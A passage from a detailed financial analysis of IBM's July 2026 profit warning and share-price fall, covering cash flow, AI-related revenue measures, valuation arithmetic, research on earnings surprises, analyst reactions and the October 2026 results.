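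Free cash flow for the half-year was well above GAAP net income of $3.38 billion and slightly above adjusted earnings of $4.61 billion. This is reassuring, particularly as IBM collects most of its cash in the second half of the year. But free cash flow is a generous measure too, because it excludes the $10.5 billion IBM spent on acquisitions and is about $1 billion higher because employees received that much of their pay in shares instead of cash.

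Free cash flow, as IBM defines it, fell by $0.3 billion in the second quarter, even though cash from operations rose by $0.9 billion. Cash from operations rose only because IBM's lending arm tied up much less cash in loans to customers than it had a year earlier, and IBM excludes such changes from free cash flow.

### Whether IBM misstated its profit

IBM's published accounts give no sign that the company misstated its profit. The full results confirmed the earnings in Krishna's letter, and the reconciliation accounts for the whole difference between GAAP and adjusted earnings.

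The balance sheet also lacks two common signs that a company is recording sales too early. One is unpaid customer bills that grow faster than sales. IBM's trade receivables rose 1.2 percent in the year to June, almost exactly in line with quarterly revenue. The other is a fall in deferred income, the money customers have paid for services not yet delivered. IBM's deferred income grew about 8 percent, to $20.4 billion, although acquisitions may have contributed.

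These checks cannot prove that the accounts are right. Quarterly figures are unaudited, and a careful deception could pass both checks. But IBM missed forecasts, which is some evidence against invented revenue, because a company willing to invent it would have had a strong reason to do so in June 2026. IBM also disputes changes the US tax authority wants to make to its 2013 to 2018 tax returns. If IBM lost, it might owe more tax than it has set aside, but a tax dispute is not evidence of false profit.

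### The generative AI "book of business"

For much of the AI boom, IBM measured its success by what it called its generative AI book of business. Generative AI produces text, code or images. IBM put the book at more than $7.5 billion in July 2025, $9.5 billion that October and $12.5 billion by January 2026. Krishna (2026) repeated the last total in his letter for IBM's annual report and described it as running from "inception to date".

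The book adds together revenue from software that customers buy outright, the value of one year of the contract for new online subscriptions, and consulting signings. Signings are the estimated value of everything a client has committed to buy, so a five-year consulting contract worth $50 million adds $50 million to the book immediately but only about $10 million a year to revenue. IBM acknowledges that no outside standard governs how it calculates signings, and that managers must estimate how firmly a client has committed.

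IBM's AI book of business is a running total, so it would keep rising even if new AI business were shrinking. It grew by about $2 billion from July to October 2025 and by about $3 billion from then to January, which suggests that new business was speeding up. These increases cannot be compared directly with quarterly revenue, because IBM may earn much of the money years later. They are even less comparable with profit, because the book excludes the cost of the work.

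IBM appears to have stopped publishing the figure. In the July 2025 results, Krishna cited it in his opening statement, and IBM defined it further down. The July 2026 release contains neither the number nor the definition, and the highlights that IBM (2026) published in October do not mention it. The reason may be harmless, since a separate count of AI contracts means less as AI becomes part of most projects. But investors lost the only figure that covered both software and consulting.

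### AI in the consulting business

Since then, IBM has reported AI's share of its consulting business instead. Kavanaugh said in July that generative AI made up about half of the quarter's consulting signings and more than 30 percent of the backlog, the work that clients have ordered but IBM has not yet done. Signings were $5.0 billion and the backlog was $30.8 billion, so generative AI accounted for about $2.5 billion of the signings and more than $9.2 billion of the backlog.

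In October he said AI made up about 30 percent of consulting revenue and 35 percent of the backlog, according to Wheatley (2026) in *IBM tops expectations as it struggles to bounce back from Q2 mainframe*. Wheatley takes the backlog figure to cover all of IBM's orders. In *IBM三季度软件收入增长8%撑起业绩，AI咨询占比提升*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 (2026) applies it to consulting alone, which fits better with what Kavanaugh said in July.

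The revenue share is the most useful of these figures because it covers work IBM has done and billed. Thirty percent of consulting's $5.3 billion is $1.6 billion a quarter, or about 9 percent of IBM's total revenue. 鲍 makes the same estimate but warns against treating it as strictly AI revenue. An AI project can include installing ordinary software, reorganising data and redesigning how an office works, much of which IBM's consultants did before generative AI existed.

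AI consulting's contribution to profit is probably smaller. If AI projects had the same 12.1 percent margin as consulting overall in the second quarter, they would make about $0.19 billion in profit a quarter, less than 5 percent of the segments' combined profit. Even at double that margin, they would contribute less than a tenth of the total.

AI has not made IBM's consulting business grow much either. Consulting revenue rose only from $5.18 billion in the second quarter of 2024 to $5.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AI projects may be replacing older kinds of consulting or becoming part of them. If so, IBM needs AI work just to keep its consulting revenue steady. Signings grew 6 percent at constant currency in the second quarter, which gives some reason to expect faster growth, although clients may spread that work over several years.

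IBM does not publish a separate margin for the work, so its profitability is harder to judge. Wheatley reports that consulting's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 28.9 percent to 27.4 percent in the third quarter, and suggests that AI projects may be the reason. Kavanaugh attributed the fall to IBM reinvesting its savings in "digital assets" as part of a move towards selling services more like software.

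The starting figure of 28.9 percent matches the margin for the second quarter of 2026, so Wheatley may be comparing consecutive quarters. If so, the fall is less worrying than it sounds. The margin had risen from 27.5 percent in the first quarter, and AI already accounted for half of new signings in the second. If the margin then fell while AI's share kept growing, these changes don't show whether AI work is more or less profitable than the rest.

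Besides AI consulting, IBM sells AI software, and Kavanaugh said nearly half of z17 customers were investing in an accelerator that runs AI on the mainframe. The company does not publish AI revenue for either segment, so AI's full share of its earnings is unknown. AI may also have raised profit by lowering IBM's own costs. IBM attributes part of its savings to AI tools for software development, sales and other internal work. If those tools produced half of the $350 million saved in selling and administration, they added about as much to second-quarter profit as AI consulting did.

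## Why a small revenue miss cut the share price by a quarter

The sales IBM missed in June are far too small to explain the fall by themselves. If every customer behind the $0.7 billion shortfall had signed three months late, the delay would have cost about $14 million, or 2 percent of the shortfall, assuming investors require a return of 8 percent a year. If all of them had cancelled, and the work would have cost IBM nothing to deliver, the loss would have been $0.7 billion before tax, about 1 percent of the $69 billion that shareholders lost on 14 July. Nearly all of the fall must therefore reflect a change in what investors expected IBM to earn in later years, or in how much they were willing to pay for those earnings.

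### The split between earnings and the price-earnings ratio

A share price equals forecast earnings per share multiplied by the forward price-earnings ratio, so any fall in the price divides into a fall in the forecast and a fall in the ratio. BofA Securities, the investment banking arm of Bank of America, published forecasts before and after the warning. According to Benzinga, it cut its forecast for 2026 from $12.47 a share to $12.02, or 3.6 percent. The two prices are then

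$290.24 = $12.47 × 23.3 on Monday, and

$217.07 = $12.02 × 18.1 on Tuesday.

If investors had still paid 23.3 times earnings on Tuesday, the lower forecast would have reduced the price to about $280, a loss of $10 a share. The other $63 of the fall came from investors paying a lower multiple of earnings.

Splitting the loss in dollars depends slightly on which change comes first. Logarithms avoid this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts:

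ln(217.07 / 290.24) = ln(12.02 / 12.47) + ln(18.06 / 23.27)

−0.2905 = −0.0368 − 0.2537

The ratio accounts for 0.2537 of 0.2905, or 87 percent of the fall. Other forecasts give almost the same answer:

| Forecast | Before | After | Change | Ratio before and after | Part of the fall due to the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BofA, 2026 | $12.47 | $12.02 | −3.6% | 23.3 and 18.1 | 87% |
| BofA, 2027 | $13.02 | $12.48 | −4.1% | 22.3 and 17.4 | 85% |
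| Consensus, 2026 | $12.55 | about $12.13 | −3.3% | 23.1 and 17.9 | 88% |

Bihani used the first consensus figure in June. The second comes from *IBM postQ*, a note by Khandelwal and Rupani (2026) for the data service Visible Alpha. They report that the consensus for 2026 rose 1.7 percent to $12.34 after IBM's full results, so it must have been about $12.13 just before. The two figures may cover different groups of analysts, so the last row is a rougher estimate than the others.

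The later rise in the consensus makes the forward ratio matter even more. By the end of July, analysts had lowered their revenue forecasts but expected IBM to earn within 2 percent of what they had expected in June. Investors who sold on 14 July because they expected a bad year for profit were mostly wrong, judging by these forecasts. But one year's profit is a small part of what a shareholder buys, and the forward ratio depends on the profits investors expect in all the years after it.

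### The growth rate that the price implied

A standard formula for valuing a company whose cash flow grows at a steady rate forever shows how much investors' expectations may have changed:

value = free cash flow over the next year / (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require for holding the shares. IBM's free cash flow was $14.7 billion in 2025, and the company forecast about $1 billion more for 2026, a forecast it kept after the warning. Khandelwal and Rupani's consensus of $15.7 billion matches that. With a discount rate of 8 percent and the market values of $273 billion and $204 billion, the implied growth rates are

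before: 8% − 15.7 / 273 = 2.2%

after: 8% − 15.7 / 204 = 0.3%

On these assumptions, investors went from expecting IBM's cash flow to grow at roughly the pace of ordinary inflation to expecting almost no growth, which after inflation means a slow decline. The discount rate is a guess, though, and the implied growth rates move one for one with it:

| Discount rate | Implied growth before | Implied growth after |
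|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.2% | −0.7% |
| 8% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 9% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 2.3% |

Nobody can therefore tell from the share price whether investors expected IBM to grow or shrink. The difference between the two columns is more dependable. It is 1.9 percentage points in every row, because subtracting one growth rate from the other cancels out the discount rate. If nothing else changed, expected long-run growth had to fall by about two percentage points for IBM's value to fall by a quarter.

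Investors could instead have kept their growth forecast of 2.2 percent and raised the return they required from 8 percent to 9.9 percent because IBM now looked riskier. The formula gives the same price either way, and in practice investors probably did both.

A two-point cut has a large effect on the price because it applies to every future year. Investors might instead have changed their forecasts only for the next ten years, and still expected growth of 2 percent a year after that. In that case, at a discount rate of 8 percent, Monday's price implied that cash flow would grow by 2.6 percent a year over the decade, and Tuesday's price implied that it would shrink by nearly 2 percent a year. A slowdown of a year or two could not produce a fall of this size.

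Implied growth also depends on which measure of cash flow is used. Khandelwal and Rupani report that analysts raised their forecast of free cash flow by 2.8 percent after the full results, so just before them it was about $15.3 billion. Using that figure for the day after the warning raises implied growth from 0.3 to 0.5 percent. Subtracting employees' share-based pay and acquisitions, which free cash flow leaves out, makes a larger difference. If they cost about $2 billion and, say, $3 billion a year, only $10.7 billion is left, and implied growth falls from 4.1 percent before the warning to 2.8 percent after it. If acquisitions are treated as a regular cost, the share prices therefore suggest that investors were rather optimistic before the warning and much less pessimistic after it than free cash flow alone implies.

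IBM's debt also made the percentage fall larger. IBM reported that it owed $62.0 billion at the end of June and held $8.2 billion of cash and securities. Adding the difference to the market value of the shares gives a value for the whole business of about $327 billion before the warning. The $69 billion loss was 21 percent of that. Shareholders bore the whole loss because IBM still owed its lenders the same amount, so the shares lost 25 percent of their value.

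### Research on missed forecasts and profit warnings

Economists have long known that a small disappointment can cause a large fall in an expensive share. The best-known study, Skinner and Sloan's *Earnings Surprises, Growth Expectations, and Stock Returns* (2002), used quarterly results of American companies from 1984 to 1996. They sorted companies by market-to-book ratio, the market value of the shares divided by shareholders' equity in the accounts. A high ratio usually means that investors expect growth. These growth companies missed forecasts at least as often as they beat them, but their shares fell much further after a miss than they rose after beating forecasts by the same amount. Once Skinner and Sloan allowed for this asymmetry, they found no difference in returns between growth shares and others. They concluded that investors had been too optimistic about growth companies and corrected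 the mistake abruptly when earnings disappointed.

IBM fits this pattern only in part. Its market value before the warning was about eight times its shareholders' equity of $34.5 billion, which would put it among growth shares. But that equity is low partly because accountants subtract the $171 billion IBM has spent on shares it now holds itself. The forward ratio is a better guide. It was about 23, above IBM's historical average of 20 but close to the 22 or so that Lichtenberg gives for the S&P 500. Investors were paying for a company with average prospects, after many years of expecting less from IBM. They had some optimism to lose, but much less than investors in a fast-growing technology company would have.

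IBM also issued a profit warning, and shares in companies that warn tend to fall further than shares in companies that don't. Kasznik and Lev (1995), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, studied American companies facing large earnings surprises. Fewer than a tenth of those heading for a serious disappointment gave investors a warning with figures in it. Over the warning and the later earnings report combined, their shares lost more than those of companies with similar shortfalls that kept quiet. Companies that warn often have other bad news as well, however, and Tucker (2007) allowed for this in *Is Openness Penalized?* Their returns were still lower up to a few days after the earnings report, but the difference disappeared when the comparison ran for three more months.

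Investors in July could take IBM's early disclosure as a sign that more bad news would follow, but Andrew Keches of Barclays found it more reassuring for other companies, according to Wallstreetcn's *IBM Plunges to Record Low* (2026). He thought that a company making such a disclosure more than a week before its report probably has a problem of its own, and that investors should not apply IBM's results directly to every software and services company.

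Bernard and Thomas (1989), in *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift*, found that share prices kept moving in the direction of an earnings surprise after the report. In a sample of nearly 85,000 quarterly reports from 1974 to 1986, shares in the tenth of companies with the best surprises did about 4 percent better over the next 60 trading days than shares in the tenth with the worst. Investors had reacted too little, rather than too much, to the news. The effect has since faded. Martineau (2022), in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, found that large companies' share prices have reflected earnings surprises on the day of the announcement since the mid-2000s. Neither study gives much reason to expect a predictable recovery or further slide in a share as widely followed as IBM's.

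IBM's own history is too short to add much. Benzinga looked at what happened after the seven earlier days since 1968 on which the shares fell at least 10 percent:

| Time after the fall | Average return after a large fall | Average return over any such period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.75% | 0.69% |
| 3 months | 9.26% | 2.01% |
| 6 months | 1.71% | 3.92% |
| 12 months | 7.15% | 8.13% |

The shares usually rebounded in the first three months, but that advantage had gone by six months. Individual cases varied widely. After the fall of 12 March 2020, early in the pandemic, IBM gained 24 percent in a year, helped by government support for the economy that has no parallel this time. After the fall of 8 April 2002, it lost another 35 percent in six months. Benzinga regards 2002 and a similar fall in December 1992 as more instructive, because both followed damage to a business that investors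 had thought safe. The argument is reasonable, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

### How analysts divided

Before the warning, 17 of 25 analysts recommended buying IBM shares, six were neutral and two recommended selling, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Wallstreetcn. Their average target price, an estimate of where the shares will trade in a year, was $300. The table shows how some of the main firms changed their targets. The last column comes from Google's summary of ratings, except for Morgan Stanley's target, which is from 中金在线's *大行评级｜大摩：大幅下调IBM目标价至190美元，维持“与大市同步”评级* (2026). A dash means these sources give no new target.

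| Firm | Before the warning | 14–15 July | 23–24 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| BofA | $330, buy | $280, buy | – |
| Citi | $375, buy | $375, buy | $245, buy |
| Oppenheimer | $350, outperform | target withdrawn, downgraded | – |
| Susquehanna | $303, neutral | – | $225, neutral |
| Morgan Stanley | $293, neutral | – | $190, neutral |
| UBS | $236, neutral | $236, neutral | $236, neutral |
| HSBC | $231, hold | $191, reduce | – |

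BofA's analyst, Wamsi Mohan, was surprised by the size of the revenue miss but still thought IBM well placed once it had dealt with its sales problems. Mohan's new price target was 29 percent above Tuesday's close. But Mohan lowered both the earnings forecasts and the multiple of earnings used to set the target. That multiple fell from 25.3 to 22.4 times BofA's 2027 forecast, a cut of 11 percent, while the multiple at which the shares traded fell 22 percent.

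HSBC thought IBM's growth was less sustainable than that of SAP, the German software company, or Accenture, according to 中金在线's *IBM(IBM.US)初步业绩不及预期股价重挫24% 遭多家华尔街机构下调盈利预期* (2026). It also saw stronger competition in quantum computing from companies such as IonQ, a concern unrelated to June's delayed contracts. Both HSBC and UBS already thought the shares too expensive before the warning, with price targets 20 and 19 percent below the market price respectively. UBS kept its target but lowered its earnings forecasts for 2026, and its analyst David Vogt expected investors to rethink IBM's software growth from 2027 onwards. Vogt doubted that Red Hat and other fast-growing products could make up for continued weakness in transaction processing, and thought IBM might need more large acquisitions.

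Oppenheimer's Param Singh reached a similar view the day after the fall. He thought IBM would struggle to achieve double-digit software growth in 2026 and 2027 without a large acquisition or the return of the delayed orders, according to 鲍's *奥本海默撤销IBM 350美元目标价*. Benzinga lists Oppenheimer's $350 and Morgan Stanley's $293 price targets as increases made in response to the warning. That is very unlikely, because both firms abandoned those targets so quickly afterwards. They probably raised them before the warning.

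Goldman Sachs wrote that the news would "fully validate the software bear case scenario", the pessimistic view that spending on AI will squeeze traditional software companies. Lichtenberg quotes this as a judgement against IBM, but Wallstreetcn's longer account suggests it was more a prediction about how investors would treat software shares in general. Goldman's IBM analyst, James Schneider, blamed some of the weakness in data and automation products on IBM's own execution, and left the valuation model unchanged until IBM could explain its forecast on the July call.

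Several analysts waited for that call and then cut their price targets sharply. Citi kept its target at $375 on the day of the fall, 73 percent above the closing price. Ten days later its target was $245, a cut of 35 percent, which was larger than the fall in the share price. Morgan Stanley also cut its target by 35 percent. It thought a recovery in the second half of the year was feasible, but that IBM's forecast left almost no room for error because it depended on a strong rebound in mainframes.

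The average price target in Google's summary was $255.78, about 15 percent lower than before the warning. That average may be slightly too high, because the summary covers three months of ratings and its highest target, $350, is the same as the one Oppenheimer had withdrawn. Analysts as a group still thought the shares had fallen too far, but by much less than the first day's comments suggested.

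### Whether the fall was excessive

Bola Rotibi of CCS Insight told SiliconANGLE that the fall felt excessive. Rotibi blamed a volatile market and uncertainty about when AI investments will pay off, and said that IBM "isn't a bad business". Moorhead told Sataua that customers could not put off buying IBM's technology for long and that demand would recover. The figures give both views some support. Analysts barely changed their profit forecasts for 2026, and if the June contracts were merely late, the fall was much too large, because a delay of one or two quarters would cost shareholders millions of dollars, not tens of billions.

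More than half of the $73 loss reversed a recent gain. IBM's shares had risen from about $249 on 22 June to more than $306 on 7 July, and were still near $290 the day before the warning. MarketBeat (2026) put their average price over the 50 trading days to 18 June at $251.20. Tuesday's close was 14 percent below that average, which makes the fall look severe but not extraordinary.

IBM has historically traded at about 20 times earnings. At that ratio, BofA's reduced earnings forecast of $12.02 a share implies a price of about $240. A fall from $290 to $240 would have returned IBM to its usual valuation on slightly lower earnings, and that accounts for about two-thirds of the day's loss. The remaining $23 a share took IBM below its usual valuation. Critics who call the fall irrational have to show either that IBM deserved its higher ratio before the warning or, which is easier to argue, that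 the last $23 was too much.

*IBM Guided to 4% to 5% Growth* (Asuncion, 2026) compares IBM's valuation with those of two technology services companies. By 22 July IBM traded at about 16 times forward earnings, down from 25 at the end of December. It was still more expensive than Tata Consultancy Services, at about 14 times, and Cognizant, at about 7. The comparison is imperfect because IBM earns most of its profit from software, while the other two mainly sell services.

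Investors also had reasons to expect worse than the published numbers. The weakness was in transaction processing, a high-margin business that Wallstreetcn puts at nearly 30 percent of software revenue. IBM's management had long argued that AI would add to demand for its existing software. Keches thought the quarter made that argument hard to sustain, because customers had cut spending on IBM's software to pay for AI-era hardware. Keches did not claim to know whether the weakness would be brief or lasting, and nobody outside IBM could have known on 14 July.

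Krishna's letter gave investors no growth rate for mainframes or transaction processing, and it put off discussing the full-year forecast until 22 July. 鲍 writes that IBM had kept its forecast, but this is not in the letter. Analysts guessed at the missing figures, and some guesses were too gloomy. Wallstreetcn reports that UBS and Goldman analysts estimated a "mid-double digits" percentage fall in transaction processing revenue, when the real fall was 8 percent. Investors had also just learned that the guidance they received in April was unreliable. Asuncion notes that law firms later announced investigations into IBM's earlier statements about its expected deals, although these were attempts to find clients for a lawsuit, not charges by a regulator.

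With so little information, a large fall can be reasonable even if the most likely explanation is harmless. As an invented example, suppose IBM was worth $290 a share if customers had only delayed their purchases, and half that, $145, if they had begun a lasting retreat. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the lower value corresponds to cash flow that shrinks by 3.5 percent a year forever. An investor who ignored the second possibility on Monday and gave it an even chance on Tuesday would have paid about $217, almost exactly the closing price. One who gave it a one-in-four chance would have paid about $254. Someone who calls the fall excessive must think the chance of a lasting retreat was well below even, or that it would have done less damage.

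The shares did not recover over the next six trading days. They lost another 2.7 percent on 15 July and closed at $205.77 on 22 July, shortly before IBM published its full results. That was 5 percent below the close on the day of the warning. If investors had sold in a panic on 14 July, buyers would probably have pushed the price back up in that time.

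## What IBM's later results showed

"This was deferral and not destruction," Krishna told analysts on 22 July, according to CRN. Later results could test that claim. Deals signed a few months late would temporarily lift revenue from transaction processing software and mainframes. If customers had cancelled instead, there would be no temporary lift, and growth would at best return to its old rate. If customers were leaving the mainframe, transaction processing revenue would keep falling as their licence agreements came up for renewal.

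### The rebound to expect from delayed deals

July's figures allow a rough prediction. Krishna's breakdown of the software shortfall implies that customers delayed buying about $200 million to $300 million of transaction processing software. IBM reported software revenue of $7.2 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Transaction processing makes up nearly 30 percent of that revenue, so it brought in about $2.1 billion. Its revenue was already barely growing, and it fell 1 percent that quarter.

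If the rest of the business stayed the same size, the delayed contracts would have these effects:

| Share of delayed software signed in the third quarter of 2026 | Growth in transaction processing |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One-third | 3% to 5% |
| Two-thirds | 6% to 10% |
| All | 10% to 14% |

Krishna said he would normally expect two-thirds to three-quarters of such deals to close over the next six months. By that estimate, a quarter to a third could still be unsigned in January 2027.

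### The July forecasts

By 22 July, three weeks after the quarter ended, customers had signed one-third of the large delayed deals. Krishna repeated the figure on Fox Business the next day, as Colombo (2026) reported in *IBM CEO addresses Wall Street tech panic after delayed enterprise software deals*. He called it "not yet full evidence, but a good indication". The first deals to close are usually those that were nearest to signing, so the speed of the first third is weak evidence about the rest.

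CRN also interviewed Chris Bogan, a sales executive at Mark III Systems, a Houston company that resells IBM products. Bogan still expected "a banner year" for its IBM business, most of which is hardware. Customers pay for Mark III's projects more from their operating departments' budgets than from their technology budgets. That would protect the company from the squeeze Krishna described, but it also makes its outlook weak evidence about the banks that postponed mainframe contracts.

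IBM lowered its revenue forecast all the same. The table shows how its main forecasts for 2026 changed, including the October revisions.

| Forecast for 2026 | Before July | 22 July | 21 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth, constant currency | over 5% | 4% to 5% | 4% to 5% |
| Software revenue growth | 10% or more | 6% to 8% | 7% to 8% |
| Increase in free cash flow | about $1 billion | about $1 billion | more than $1 billion |

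In July IBM also raised its forecast for infrastructure, from a small decline to low single-digit growth, because Power, storage and the z17 were selling well over the year as a whole.

One percentage point of annual revenue growth is a little under $0.7 billion, about the same as the second-quarter miss. At 4 percent growth, IBM would recover almost none of the shortfall in 2026, and at 5 percent it would recover most of it. Kavanaugh called the 4 percent "an anchor", meaning a level of growth at which cost savings would still protect earnings and cash flow, and said it was "not our aspiration". He said the lower end of the software forecast allowed for further delays.

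Exchange rates did not contribute to the cut. IBM expected them to have no net effect on growth for the year. They had added about 1.5 percentage points in the first half, so IBM's forecast implied that they would reduce reported growth in the second half. In the third quarter, reported revenue did grow more slowly than revenue at constant currency.

IBM planned to use its wider sales coverage to reach customers outside the thousand largest American companies, mainly with Red Hat, HashiCorp, Confluent, storage and watsonx, its set of AI products. Customers buy much of this software by subscription, so success would make IBM less dependent on large contracts signed in the last days of a quarter. Reducing that dependence substantially would take years, and IBM said it still wanted the large contracts because they lead customers to adopt more of its products. The technical staff it wanted to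 hire included forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's business to get new technology running.

### The third quarter

On 21 October IBM reported third-quarter revenue of $17.1 billion, up 5 percent, or 6 percent at constant currency. According to Wheatley, analysts had expected $16.82 billion. Adjusted earnings were $2.95 a share, against a consensus of $2.86. Analysts had cut their revenue forecasts after July, which made them easier to beat.

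GAAP net income rose 26 percent, from $1.74 billion to $2.19 billion, mostly because IBM's effective tax rate fell to about 12 percent from roughly 28 percent a year earlier. Pre-tax profit rose only 3 percent. Adjusted pre-tax profit, which rose 9 percent, is a better measure of how the business did.

| Revenue change on a year earlier | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction processing | −8% | +9% |
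| Hybrid cloud (Red Hat) | +11% | +11% |
| Automation | +4% | −3% |
| Data | +19% | +19% |
| IBM Z mainframes | −42% | −20% |
| Distributed infrastructure (Power and storage) | +37% | +31% |
| Infrastructure support | −1% | −3% |

Transaction processing grew about as much as would be expected if customers had signed for around two-thirds of the delayed software. Its revenue over the second and third quarters combined was almost the same as a year earlier. That is consistent with a delay in a business that was barely growing, and hard to reconcile with customers rapidly leaving the mainframe.

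The product cycle may also explain part of the rebound. Futurum's *IBM Q3 FY 2025* attributed the weakness in transaction processing a year earlier to customers spending on z17 hardware first. Those customers might have bought more software in 2026 even if no deal had slipped in June. The rebound was also measured against a quarter in which revenue had fallen, though only by 1 percent.

Automation, by contrast, fell 3 percent from a high base, having risen 24 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The June delays had also affected automation less than other software, so it had little to gain when the delayed business returned.

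Much of the growth in software still came from acquisitions. In the second quarter they added about $370 million, and software revenue would not have grown without them. If they added the same amount again, software revenue grew about 3 percent without them, or about $0.2 billion. Transaction processing alone grew by nearly the same amount, so the other software lines together hardly grew without acquisitions.

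### What management said about the remaining deals

IBM's October release does not mention the delayed deals, but Kavanaugh said the delays had begun to ease, according to ServerNews' *IBM увеличила прогноз по выручке от ПО* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on Reuters and CNBC. He attributed about 25 percent of transaction processing revenue to deals carried over from the second quarter and the other 75 percent to new business.

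Kavanaugh must have meant a quarter of something smaller than transaction processing's total revenue. Taken literally, a quarter would be almost $0.6 billion, more than the whole software shortfall in June. The total also includes regular charges to existing customers, which are not new business. There are two likely candidates for the smaller amount.

He may have meant a quarter of the growth. Revenue rose by about $190 million, so the carried-over deals would have brought in less than $50 million, or 16 to 24 percent of the value of the delayed transaction processing software. That share is low, given that customers had signed a third of the delayed deals by 22 July, although those could have been the smaller ones. The line would then have grown about 7 percent without June's contracts, which would be its best performance for some time.

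Or he may have meant 25 percent of the new licences that customers bought that quarter. IBM does not publish that total. If it was, hypothetically, $600 million, the carried-over deals would have been worth $150 million and accounted for 7 of the 9 points of growth. Underlying growth would then be about 2 percent, and the line's revenue would soon be nearly flat again.

In both readings, some of the June deals were later signed. The readings differ on how many remain unsigned and whether the rebound will last. A count of the unsigned contracts would help settle both questions.

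### Whether the mainframe recovered

Mainframe sales are harder to interpret. Growth rates for the parts of the infrastructure segment allow the same kind of estimate as for the second quarter, with similar rounding errors:

| Estimated revenue, $ billion | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Z mainframes | 1.75 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Power and storage | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

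Mainframe sales fell by about $0.2 billion from the second quarter to the third. The year-on-year percentage decline still shrank because the comparison no longer included the z17's launch quarter.

Third-quarter mainframe revenue may include some purchases delayed from June. If customers had put off $0.2 billion of purchases that month and made two-thirds of them by September, revenue without those late purchases would have been about $0.69 billion, 32 percent lower than a year earlier. If customers made none of the delayed purchases by September, the underlying fall was the reported 20 percent. Either fall is possible six quarters into a product cycle, so the hardware figures cannot show whether the June orders were late or lost. IBM also introduced smaller z17 models in early July, which may have brought in sales unrelated to the June deals.

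Sales of Power and storage don't fit easily with Krishna's account. If customers bought less IBM software in June because they were spending on scarce equipment, software sales should have recovered most easily once that spending slowed. Yet customers bought about as much of this equipment from IBM in the third quarter as in the second, and sales of transaction processing software recovered anyway. This may be partly because IBM was delivering the nearly $500 million of orders left over from June, for which customers had already found the money. Memory prices were also expected to rise much more slowly after June, so customers had less reason to buy servers before anything else.

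### Why IBM did not raise its revenue forecast

IBM raised the bottom of its software forecast in October but did not change its forecast for total revenue. Much of the reason is that software is about 45 percent of revenue, so another point of software growth adds less than half a point to the total. Consulting had also fallen behind IBM's July forecast of low to mid single-digit percentage growth for the year. At constant currency, it grew only 1 percent in the first half and 2 percent in the third quarter.

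The fourth quarter also matters more than any other. IBM's revenue in 2025 was about $67.5 billion, of which the last three months supplied $19.7 billion. Weighting the constant-currency growth rates for the first three quarters of 2026 by the previous year's revenue gives

(6% × 14.5 + 1% × 17.0 + 6% × 16.3) / 47.8 ≈ 4.2%.

To reach 4 percent growth for the full year, IBM needs fourth-quarter growth of about 3.5 percent. To reach 5 percent, it needs about 7 percent, faster than in any quarter of 2026 so far. After July, management had good reason not to raise the forecast, because doing so would have committed IBM to an even stronger fourth quarter, when many of the deciding contracts would again be due for signature in the last weeks.

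IBM was in a stronger position on cash flow. Free cash flow for the first nine months was $7.8 billion, up $0.6 billion from a year earlier, with all of the increase coming in the third quarter. To raise free cash flow by just over $1 billion for the full year, IBM would need to generate about $0.4 billion more in the fourth quarter than it did in the same quarter of 2025. It expected most of the cash tied up in parts to return by December.

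*IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Krishna would not discuss growth in 2027. He pointed to Red Hat, where growth in bookings, the value of new contracts, had returned to the high teens, and said that such growth generally leads to good revenue growth. Red Hat's recent record only partly supports this. Futurum reported bookings growth of about 20 percent in the third quarter of 2025, but revenue growth then slowed from 14 percent to 10 or 11 percent in each of the first three quarters of 2026.

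### The share price and the threat of lawsuits

IBM's shares barely moved after the July results, staying near $206 in late trading, 29 percent below their price just before the warning. News that a third of the deals had closed did not lift the shares, perhaps because IBM announced the lower forecast at the same time.

In October, IBM's shares rose more than 4 percent during the regular session, before the company published its results. Wheatley reports that they lost the whole gain in late trading, and *ROUNDUP* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, also describes a fall despite surprisingly strong figures. ServerNews describes a rise of about 4 percent in late trading. It may have caught an early reaction that did not last, or confused late trading with the regular session.

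Wheatley suggests that profitability was one reason for investors' doubts. IBM's adjusted gross margin was 58.5 percent, below the 59.1 percent analysts expected, and the margin in consulting had narrowed. The unchanged revenue forecast probably mattered too. Investors who had bought earlier in the day got the good results they were hoping for, but those results gave little reason to expect faster growth in 2027, which had been the larger question since July.

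The law firms that announced investigations in July would have a difficult case to make. To win damages for securities fraud in the United States, shareholders generally have to prove that a company made a false or misleading statement and that its managers knew this or were reckless about it, so a wrong forecast is not enough. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 also protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. IBM invokes that law in its results releases, and the company's list of risks includes a downturn in customers' spending budgets.

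A lawsuit would therefore depend on what managers knew about the contracts and when they knew it. Internal sales records could contradict Krishna's account that customers had fully intended to sign, but the contracts that have since closed make it harder to argue that IBM invented the demand.

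## The theory of two bubbles, in share prices and in earnings

Lichtenberg's article used IBM to introduce a theory about the whole stock market from Steve Hanke, a professor of applied economics at Johns Hopkins University. Hanke told Lichtenberg that he does not follow IBM's shares closely. He was more interested in the huge profits American banks had reported the same day. "We really have two bubbles in markets," he said. One is a valuation bubble, in which share prices are very high relative to earnings. The other, which he thinks is more dangerous, is an earnings bubble, in which profits are too high to last.

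Hanke had already warned about share prices in the spring. BeInCrypto's *Steve Hanke Warns Stock Market Bubble* quotes him as saying that both his "Bubble Detector" and a comparison of bond and share yields put American shares in bubble territory. His exact words on the earnings bubble are harder to establish, because the July article paraphrases him as saying that the worse mispricing is in the earnings, while Lichtenberg's *Wall Street bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real* (2026), published in August, prints the same sentence in quotation marks.

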